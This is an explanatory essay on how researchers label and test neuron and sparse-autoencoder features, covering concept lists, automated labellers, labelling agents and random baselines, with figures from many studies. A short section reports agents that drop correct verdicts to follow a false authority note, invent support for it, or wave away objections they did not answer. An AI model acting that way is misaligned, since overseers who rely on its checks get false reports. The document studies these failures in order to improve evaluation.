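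Matching can give equally odd labels to units in real networks. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) matched units from a model trained to classify bird species against a general set of annotated scenes, because the bird photographs lacked suitable annotations. One of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The unit did overlap with pool tables in those scenes, but the bird data contains no pool tables, so the label doesn't help explain how the model tells birds apart. When 100 participants rated the relevance of labels from 1 to 5, labels from the general scenes averaged 1.51, while those from a list made for birds averaged 4.30.

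### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

If no single concept fits, a researcher can combine concepts into a longer label. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search starts with the best single concepts, combines each with every concept on the list, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU and repeats.

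Labelling a unit with a formula of several concepts can correct a misleading name. One unit in an image network had the single-concept label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Across the layer's 512 units, mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

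Part of that rise is automatic. A search that allows long formulas still includes the short ones, so the best score can't fall. A small overlap is also enough to raise the score. If a formula has an IoU of J, adding a concept with OR helps whenever the unit is on in more than J/(1 + J) of the newly covered area. For an IoU of 0.059, that threshold is 5.6%, so about 94% of the new area can lie outside the unit's activations. By chance, the unit would be on in about 0.5% of the new area, so the additions are not pure noise, but they may have little to do with the unit.

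Allowing formulas also adds many more candidates, since 1,105 concepts give about 12 billion formulas of length three. If all of them were independent, the highest correlation expected by chance would be about 80% higher than for single concepts. The real increase is smaller, because many formulas are nearly the same and the search skips most of them. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, counted about 40,000 scored formulas per unit. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a search of this kind can miss the best formula, so the "best match" is only the best of the formulas that were scored.

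Even a meaningless label can have a high IoU. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into five ranges and found a formula for each. The lowest range usually got labels like "black OR blue OR grey". So did every range in an untrained network, which suggests that the search returns such labels when there is nothing to find. Yet in the trained network the lowest range had a mean IoU of 0.27, against 0.09 for the highest. Large areas overlap by chance. For example, if a label covers half of all pixels and a unit is active on a third of all pixels, the expected IoU is 0.25.

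Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, proposed a check that doesn't reward length in this way. They take all the images that contain the labelled concept or formula and count the share in which the unit is on somewhere inside the labelled area. Adding a concept with OR brings in more images, and if the unit ignores most of them, the score falls. They compared single concepts with formulas of length three in four image networks:

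| Network | Formula wins on IoU | Formula wins on detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% of units | 43.2% of units |
| AlexNet | 100% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 42.8% |

So for about half of the units, the longer label described images that the unit detected less consistently. But detection accuracy is a form of coverage, so it is also biased towards narrow labels. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose the formulas, 438 of ResNet-18's 512 units went back to a single concept, and the scores became less closely related to the model's accuracy. Detection accuracy worked better for deciding when to stop adding concepts.

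Formulas also can't add a concept that the list lacks. Mu and Andreas's method labelled one unit "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". From the images, they concluded that it detects vertical rails, which the dataset doesn't annotate. They examined 128 units by hand and judged 88 meaningful. For 28 of those, the images seemed to share something, but the words in the formula had no obvious connection. They suggest missing concepts as one possible reason much of the units' behaviour remained unexplained.

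The choice of list can also change what a study concludes about a whole network. Mu and Andreas found that the image network was more accurate when units with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The list for that network consisted of common words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. A unit could therefore score well only by following a superficial cue, which is a poor guide to the right answer. If the list had contained better concepts for the task, units with a high IoU might have been associated with higher accuracy there too.

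### Features for reasoning

A list can also have a single entry. Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing an SAE's latents on text that contains reasoning and text that doesn't. As in the boat example, anything else that differs between the two sets of text can be mistaken for reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens.

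Their reasoning text came from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, both with worked-out answers. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection consisting mostly of web text. They cut everything into passages of 64 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and recorded each latent's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

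d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

The top 100 became the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, conventionally a medium to large effect, depending on the model, layer and collection.

The candidates separated reasoning from ordinary text only weakly. In one model, the researchers also picked the 100 latents that best separated the two by AUC. Their mean AUC was 0.667, so on average a reasoning passage activated such a latent more than an ordinary passage did only two times in three. The choice of candidates also depended heavily on the collection of text. The top 100 for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions had only between 11 and 32 latents in common. The overlap should have been much larger if most of them tracked reasoning itself.

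#### Inserting words

Ma and colleagues mainly tested whether a few words were enough to activate a candidate latent. For each one, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted three of them into ordinary passages. They also tried short phrases and tokens with their usual context, and kept the strongest effect.

In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and collection, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted words with at least a small effect (d of at least 0.2), and between 23% and 66% with a large one (d of at least 0.8). In the combination with the fewest responsive candidates, inserting words raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the words reproduced much less of the response for a typical latent.

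Whether such a result counts against a label depends on the label. Inserting "dog" should activate a dog feature, but inserting three words into a web page doesn't create an argument, so it shouldn't activate a reasoning feature. A latent that responds slightly to "therefore" might still respond to real reasoning as well, so large effects are much better evidence against a reasoning label than small ones.

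#### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidates didn't respond to inserted words. For 248 of these, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each latent detected and write passages to disprove the guess. A false positive was a non-reasoning passage that raised the latent's activation above half of its maximum on reasoning text. A false negative was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that left the activation below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three of each.

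It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature, and was highly confident about 236. Many responded to phrases that people use to introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This shows that the latents don't follow reasoning reliably, but it doesn't give their error rates. A long enough search will find a few failures in almost any detector, just as a search through enough labels will find a match. Even a latent that was right 95% of the time could have failed. The word-insertion test is more informative here because it measures an average effect over many passages. The same language model also wrote the tests and gave the verdict, and the study has no example of a feature that passes.

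#### Steering

Ma and colleagues also tested whether steering the model with three of the top candidates would improve its reasoning. They added each latent's direction at twice its maximum activation while the model answered competition mathematics problems (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Test | No steering | Latent 1053 | Latent 0 | Latent 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
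| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls the changes "minimal", which is true only of the last latent. None of the three improved the model. But as with the "transit infrastructure" latent, steering this far beyond the usual range is weak evidence about what a latent does at ordinary strength, and the researchers don't treat steering as a reliable test.

#### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

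Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for expecting such results. They assume that the activations on a reasoning passage have two parts. One is a fixed direction of strength a, for a cue such as the word "wait". The other has overall strength b but varies from passage to passage and is spread evenly over n directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. In their simplified version of an SAE, the sparsity penalty λ reduces each coordinate by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than λ/2.

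The cue shrinks from a to a − λ/2. Each of the other coordinates has a typical size of only b/√n, so nearly all of them become zero when n is large. With a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and n = 100, the cue keeps 75% of its size, while the expected squared size of the other part falls to at most 1.4% of its original value. This leaves a latent for "wait" but none for reasoning.

The calculation assumes, though, that reasoning has no stable direction. If it had one, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue. The result therefore explains how cue latents could dominate, but leaves open whether reasoning lacks a stable direction in real models. The paper also acknowledges that information about reasoning may be spread across many latents, where a search for single features would miss it. Its warning extends to other behaviours that researchers look for by contrasting examples, including deception.

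### Testing without the cue words

One response is to train SAEs on longer stretches of text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average a model's activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens before passing them to the SAE, so a single "wait" has little effect. Their Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the chunk's own average. Their Cross-Chunk version predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which favours information that the two passages share even if they use different words.

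The researchers compared these with two SAEs trained on single tokens, BatchTopK and Temporal, using the same model and data. They listed five kinds of reasoning: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind. The researchers used 400 of them to choose one latent for that kind and kept 100 for testing. They set each latent's cutoff so that it would respond to no more than 5% of ordinary documents, and then made no further changes.

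The language model then rewrote every test passage in two ways. The cue-free version kept the reasoning but left out the words that usually signal it. For backtracking, it might describe travellers who find a road blocked and take another, without using "wait" or "actually". The cue-only version used those words in a passage with no such reasoning, such as one about a sign that reads "wait by the entrance".

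On cue-free backtracking, the Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the passages, while both token-level latents detected under 5%. Since the cutoffs allowed responses to up to 5% of ordinary documents, the token-level latents did no better on these passages than they might on unrelated text. On the original passages, with cues intact, Temporal had the highest average recall of all the SAEs, so testing only on those passages would have led to choosing the wrong method.

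The advantage is less striking over all five kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues' score averages the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. Three versions of an SAE that combines the two chunk objectives scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, against 46.6% for BatchTopK and 25.9% for Temporal. A detector that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the chunk-level latents did better than that, but not by a wide margin.

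The test's design also made it harder for the token-level SAEs. The cue-only passages had to include words that activated the BatchTopK and Temporal latents, and the cue-free passages had to leave such words out. Neither set was tailored to the chunk-level latents in this way. A Mean-Chunk latent for backtracking might have its own cues, such as talk of obstacles and detours, and the test wouldn't reveal them. A language model wrote all the reasoning passages, and the results cover only one layer of one model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The five kinds of reasoning were also chosen in advance, so the experiment couldn't have found a sixth.

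### What lists are good for

That last limit also made the experiment possible. Because the researchers had named and defined backtracking beforehand, they could choose a latent, fix its cutoff and then write passages on which it might fail. A label invented to fit the latent's best examples would have been much harder to refute.

Researchers can also use a list to build the features they expect and compare learned features against them. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had shown which facts the model uses, such as the names and their order. The researchers used labelled examples to construct directions for these facts, checked that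 editing them changed the answers as predicted, and then compared SAEs with them. The SAEs found interpretable latents for the task, but these gave less control over the model than the constructed directions. Without the list, the researchers could not have told how much the SAEs had missed. However, the comparison depends on knowing the right concepts, which is much less realistic for most of what a large model does than for a well-studied task.

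Errors in a list can at least be inspected. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a check on a repackaged version of Broden that uses cropped images. The researchers expected to find concepts that their image model couldn't recognise, but when they inspected the lowest-scoring concepts, they found that the annotations were wrong. They removed 27 of the 170 concepts, including "eye", "mouth" and "clock". Even a perfect eye detector would have scored badly against those labels. The 143 concepts they kept may also contain errors, since they describe inspecting only the lowest-scoring ones.

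### Finding the features first

Another approach is to find the features before naming them. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan et al., 2024) trained an SAE on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space. It then compared each latent's direction with CLIP's representations of the 20,000 most common English words and named the latent after the closest word. The SAE is trained without these words, so it can learn a latent that none of them describes.

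The names still depend on the vocabulary. Two latents were named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those two terms to the vocabulary, each latent got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Anyone who saw only the city names might conclude that the model had a feature for each city.

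The method also reports how close each latent is to its assigned word, which gives some warning when a name fits badly. In a user study, latents further from their assigned word tended to have less consistent images. A researcher could leave those latents unnamed instead of accepting the nearest word. But a low closeness score could mean either that the latent is meaningless or that the vocabulary is too small. Rao and colleagues found some latents with consistent images but inaccurate names, which suggests that the vocabulary was too small in at least some cases.

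La Rosa and Gilpin let the user extend the list during the analysis. Their method uses an image model that can outline whatever the user names, so adding a concept requires no new annotation. One neuron's formula consisted of terms for brands and trade names and had an IoU of 0.093. After looking at the images, they thought the neuron responded to shops and shop windows, neither of which was on the list. When they added these concepts, the search produced a formula that included them and had a higher IoU.

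The search provides some protection here because it ignores suggested concepts that score worse than the existing ones. But it would accept any that scored better, including another correlate. The person who suggested "shop window" had also already seen the images the label was meant to explain.

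## Labels written after seeing the examples

Automated labelling always starts with the examples, and a person or a language model then looks for a name that fits them. Researchers don't need a list of concepts, so a label can describe something nobody thought of beforehand. But most small sets of examples have something in common, so a label may fit the examples it was based on and little else.

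### How automated labelling works

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Most later methods follow the same steps. One language model is given the passages that activate a feature most and proposes a theme they share. Another uses only the label to predict where the feature will activate in test passages, and the automated labelling score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations.

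The predictions can take several forms. In simulation, the scoring model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, it predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted tokens in a passage fit the label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, favours detection over simulation partly because smaller and faster models can do it reliably.

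Some systems write several candidate labels and keep the best. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes one from the research lab Transluce that picks the label with the highest simulation score. As with InterPLM's searches, that score will be too high unless the researcher measures it again on new data. With 20 equally good candidates and independent measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would be too high by about 0.09 on average. Transluce's system also gives titles to groups of neurons but doesn't test those titles against any activations.

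Reading only the top examples causes a different problem, because the label may not fit the passages below them. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, an informal blog post, describes an SAE latent whose three strongest activations came from passages about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website. A language model that saw the top five passages wrote a label about Redbubble. But the fourth passage resembled a honey shop's FAQ, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. Across 40 latents, labels written from the top five passages scored close to chance on the next ten. The test was small, and its author suspects that the scoring method may also be at fault.

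A labeler asked to find a theme in a set of examples also tends to find one. The OpenAI project produced a label for every one of roughly 300,000 neurons, but only about 1,700 of the labels scored at least 0.8.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration that top examples can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a small language model from 2018, by reading the sentences that activated it most in a collection of Quora questions. All of them asked about the meaning of a song, so "song titles" seemed a good label.

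They then repeated the search on sentences from Wikipedia. The top sentences now described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who used only one dataset would have found a clear theme and had no reason to doubt it.

To see how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They didn't know whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones.

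| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so finding a pattern wasn't evidence that BERT used that neuron for anything in particular. For about half of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, at least one annotator also saw a pattern.

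Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end change with the dataset. Across the four datasets in the study, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

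Pooling the datasets might not have exposed the problem. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, a neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset were all higher than its ten highest in the other. The top ten in the combined data would then all come from one dataset, and the labeller would see a single clear theme.

These exact rates may not carry over to newer models or to SAE latents, because the study used one summary vector per sentence from a small model. But the results are a good reason to look at each kind of text separately before trusting a label.

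### Why wrong labels can score well

The usual scores for checking labels like these almost completely miss the error of making a label too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high simulation score for this feature, even though it is much too broad.

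Suppose a collection of text contains 10,000 uses of "stop", of which 500 follow "don't" or "can't". The label then has a selectivity of 100%, because the feature activates only on "stop", but a coverage of just 5%. The test combines top examples with random passages. In the top examples, nearly every "stop" belongs to one of the two phrases, and the random passages rarely contain the word. A scoring model that marks every "stop" will be right almost everywhere, because the test lacks passages that could prove it wrong, such as one about a bus stop.

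Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become rarer and more specific. Testing enough passages to catch such errors was very expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used a cheaper method that shortens an activating passage until the latent stops activating. Shortening "please don't stop", for example, should show that "don't" is necessary for activation. But the method can only describe patterns of tokens, so it would be little help with a latent for sarcasm.

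Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show with a simple calculation how easily a bad label can get a perfect score. Imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the label "year 2000 and 2001". The OpenAI score used ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The label makes a mistake only where "2001" occurs. If a share p of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

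1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 0.1%, the chance of an error is about 0.5%, so the label would usually get a perfect score even though it is wrong about half of what it names. (The real chance is somewhat higher, since passages about 2000 are more likely than others to mention 2001.) A researcher would need about 3,000 random passages to have a 95% chance of finding one "2001", but one who starts from the label can write a sentence containing "2001".

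#### An audit of 300 labels

Huang and colleagues used this approach on 300 of the OpenAI labels, drawn at random from those that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for other strings that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the label.

On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the strings that fit its label (coverage), and 50% of the strings that activated it fit the label (selectivity). The mean F1 was 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in one about groceries. It also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

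The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original scores, so a label that originally scored 0.95 was no more likely to do well in the audit than one that scored 0.8. The audit covered only labels with high original scores, so the original score may still separate good labels from terrible ones.

The labels did contain information, since the F1 was zero when the researchers paired them with random neurons. The audit was also stricter than the original claim. It counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues had said only that a score above 0.8 meant the label accounted for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. A label could meet that description and still fail on weak activations, though a neuron's complete lack of response to "Thursday" is harder to explain this way.

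Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their labels suggested. For a "years" neuron, they would give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no such effect. The neuron may be only one of many that carry the year, so this result is better evidence against using the labels to edit a model than against the labels as descriptions of what activates the neurons.

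High average scores are also weak evidence about what a network has learned, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for networks with random weights.

### Goodfire's case for neuron labels

A 2023 model wrote the labels in that audit after a single reading of the top examples. Current methods are much better. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for them. The study comes from Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools. Goodfire was evaluating its own method, so it had an interest in a good result.

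The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and then write a description, instead of asking a language model for a theme once. They focused on strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, and tested the descriptions in several ways.

#### Detection

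A language model given only the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This rules out descriptions unrelated to the neuron and counts against ones that are much too narrow, since the label "dogs" for a pets neuron would miss the passages about cats. But the "stop" label would pass this test easily, because random text rarely contains the word.

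An accuracy of 95% can also sound better than it would be in use. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages. In a million passages, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag nearly 50,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. The result for Goodfire's neurons would be better if most of the errors were missed activations rather than false alarms.

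#### Simulation

The researchers also removed neurons from the model, which made its predictions worse, and then put back activations that a language model had simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, not of the total damage. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 could be undone, the simulated activations would have undone about 5.8.

This test is harder than detection because the description has to predict which tokens activate the neuron and how strongly. A description of only a passage's general topic would probably do badly. The result also concerns the effect on the model's predictions, which a plain correlation does not measure. But the result applies to strong activations, and a label such as "stop" could still do well on those.

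#### Writing new inputs

Given a description, a language model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions aren't just summaries of the corpus. It also tests for labels that are too broad, because a writer who knew only "stop" would often write sentences that don't activate the neuron. A label that is too narrow could still pass, since a text full of references to dogs might activate a pets neuron more than any natural passage does. A single very strong response also shows only that some texts fitting the description activate the neuron, not that most do.

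The tests are more convincing together than separately, because detection catches many labels that are too narrow and writing new inputs catches some that are too broad. Passages that nearly fit a label would test its boundaries better than random text would.

#### Random directions and weak activations

Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions when analyzing what neurons compute. A similar comparison would be useful for the labels: the same agents would describe random directions, and those descriptions would be tested by detection, simulation and input writing. BERT's random directions had themes as often as its neurons did, so a high score for neurons would distinguish them from random directions only if random directions scored much lower.

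The focus on strong activations is reasonable if weak ones matter little to the model. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested this on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. Even in the model Goodfire used, the rule kept about 18% of the active neurons once one always-on expert was counted. A description that covers only the strongest few percent would therefore leave out more of what matters in many other models. A small average loss can also hide a large effect on rare inputs.

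*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply concerned with those rare inputs, asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on. It suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and sequences with patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. The BERT problem applies here too, because a description that works on ordinary web text may fail on a jailbreak, where a safety researcher would most want to rely on it.

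Descriptions of what activates a neuron can also miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 that pushes the model towards the word "John" for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, and the automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The researchers see this as a point in favour of neurons, which may look less confusing when one also reads their outputs.

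### Do labelling agents show confirmation bias?

An agent can test a label by writing passages that the corpus lacks, but this helps only if those passages might prove the label wrong.

MAIA, a 2024 agent for image models, can inspect a neuron's top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones before it writes a label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with four other methods on 200 neurons from two image networks. Human raters marked which images showed the concept in each label, and the researchers estimated the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset. The correlation averaged 0.12 for MAIA's labels, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, and 0.19 for the best method.

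Errors by the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time, probably lowered all of these figures. Two of the researchers had developed the winning method. They think methods based on language models did poorly partly because they focus on the top images and write labels that are too specific. That would fit confirmation bias, but an agent could make the same mistake simply because it saw too few weak activations.

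*Failing to Falsify* (2026) provides more direct evidence by building on Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people try to discover the rule behind a sequence of numbers. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two" and test it with sequences like 8-10-12. They never try 1-2-3, which would disprove their guess because the rule is any rising sequence. The paper studies the same weakness in language models that form a hypothesis and choose their own tests. A labelling agent would make this mistake if it guessed that a neuron detects pets and tested the guess by writing ten passages about dogs.

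Agents can also misjudge evidence they already have. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had agents check whether other agents had completed a task. A single false note from a supposed authority overturned up to 40% of an agent's correct verdicts, even though the agent had collected decisive evidence. Some agents reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, some invented support for it, and some stopped checking at the first sign that the note was right. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it.

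A first label could influence a labelling agent in a similar way, especially if another model wrote it. But a note from an authority is a stronger cue than a tentative guess, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to labelling.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case without any such note. A research agent concluded from data it had generated that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on a task. It then asked whether its data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and dismissed the possibility for reasons that didn't address it. An earlier version of its data had allowed 100% accuracy. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but the case shows that asking an agent to list objections isn't enough.

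The design of a labelling agent can make these errors more or less likely. *SAGE* (2025) divides the work among several language models. One proposes explanations, another writes test passages, a third analyses the activations, and a reviewer can accept, reject, refute or refine each explanation. Separating the reviewer from the model that proposes explanations is sensible, but the loop continues until the reviewer accepts one, and each extra round is another chance to accept a wrong explanation. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) ranks its hypotheses, so one always comes first, even if all of them are poor.

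*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that look for the latent matching a given concept, has a better safeguard. The agent can write up to 64 texts per request while it searches, but its final score comes from separate texts it never sees. Choosing convenient examples during the search therefore can't raise the score directly. *From Input to Output* (2026) addresses the "John" problem with an agent that also changes a latent's activation and observes which words become more likely. The agent then revises its account of the latent's inputs and outputs together.

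### A stricter procedure

A better test of the pets neuron would go roughly as follows:

1. Set aside fresh data before anyone reads an example, preferably from several kinds of text.
2. Show the labeller weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones, and allow the answer "no label".
3. Write down the label together with its predictions. If the label is "pets", passages about goldfish and tortoises should activate the neuron. Passages about wolves, zoo animals or a vet's new car shouldn't. Most weak activations should also involve pets.
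4. Decide how many errors are acceptable.
5. Test the predictions on the fresh data and on newly written passages, and report each group separately.
6. If the label fails, reject it or revise it, and test any revision on data that played no part in the change.

EleutherAI's version of detection already does part of this, since it draws activating examples from across the range of activation strengths. But its inactive examples are random, so it still needs near misses.

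Reporting the groups separately matters because a pooled score can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose someone tests the label "stop" on 100 active passages, 100 random ones and 10 that use the word in other ways. If the label is right on all of the active passages, 99 of the random ones and none of the last 10, its overall accuracy is still about 95%.

Ten near misses are also too few to approve a label. Even if a label is right on 20 out of 20 near misses, its true error rate on such passages could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 60 out of 60, the limit falls to about 5%. An agent can easily write 60 passages, though a person should check that they are near misses and don't all repeat the same idea.

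Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, did part of such a procedure on image networks. They first dropped neurons whose highest activations didn't stand out clearly from their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, they grouped the 20 images that activated it most by similarity and chose candidate labels for each group from a fixed list. They then used an image generator to draw new pictures of each candidate and measured how often these activated the neuron strongly.

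One neuron had two candidate labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", both based on its top images. New pictures of curly coats activated it 98% of the time, but pictures of beards only 26%. Someone who looked only at the original images could have accepted either label.

Across a layer of ResNet-50, the final labels activated their neurons 86% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect using the same word list. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the method removes labels that do badly on the same measure used in this comparison. The researchers also compared the methods on the network's final layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. Both methods' labels were about equally similar to the correct names, with scores of 0.791 and 0.787. So verification was good at removing labels that failed to activate a neuron, but there is little sign that it found more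 accurate ones.

The test also checks only whether pictures that fit the label activate the neuron. If the neuron labeled with a curly coat really responds to all dogs, pictures of curly-coated dogs will activate it and the label will pass. To find the mistake, Ji and colleagues would also need pictures of smooth-coated dogs and of curly-haired animals that aren't dogs.

Their first step allows for "no label", since it leaves some neurons unnamed. But it depends only on how activations are distributed, and a neuron can have a few very high activations that share no theme. A more direct check is to mix sets of random passages in with the real ones, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with their annotators, and count how often the labeller still names a theme. If it does so for half of the random sets, then its naming a theme for a real feature is very weak evidence that the feature has one.

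## Random baselines and what they show

Mixing random passages in with the real ones is a small example of a null baseline, in which a researcher runs the analysis where there is nothing to find to see what results it produces. In the best-known case, from 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

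*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same exercise with a language model. Its authors gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence, took the main directions of variation in each layer, and checked which of these correlated with whether the review was positive. Several did, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The authors deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive a correction.

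They also found that a probe trained on the random network's activations predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. Luck is a poor explanation for this. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "terrible". The information about sentiment was real, but it came from the text, since the network had learned nothing.

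### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together:

- *Estimation error.* The result depends on the random seed, the dataset or a missing correction. The salmon belongs here.
- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a model spreads its information about pets over a curved surface in activation space, no single direction will capture it.
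- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim.* The researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by showing that a probe can decode sentiment and concluding that the network computes it.

Random baselines help with luck and with many mismatches, but they do little about non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem. Its example is a tiny network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches off B finds that the output is still correct and concludes that A alone produces it. Someone who switches off A concludes the same about B. Both explanations would easily beat a random network. To distinguish them, a researcher has to set A to 1 while X is 0. The output then becomes 1, which contradicts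 the explanation based only on B. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out the explanation based only on A, leaving the one that includes both units.

### A test against random networks

The paper also turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher chooses a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on B random versions of the network. The p-value is

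p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least T) / (B + 1)

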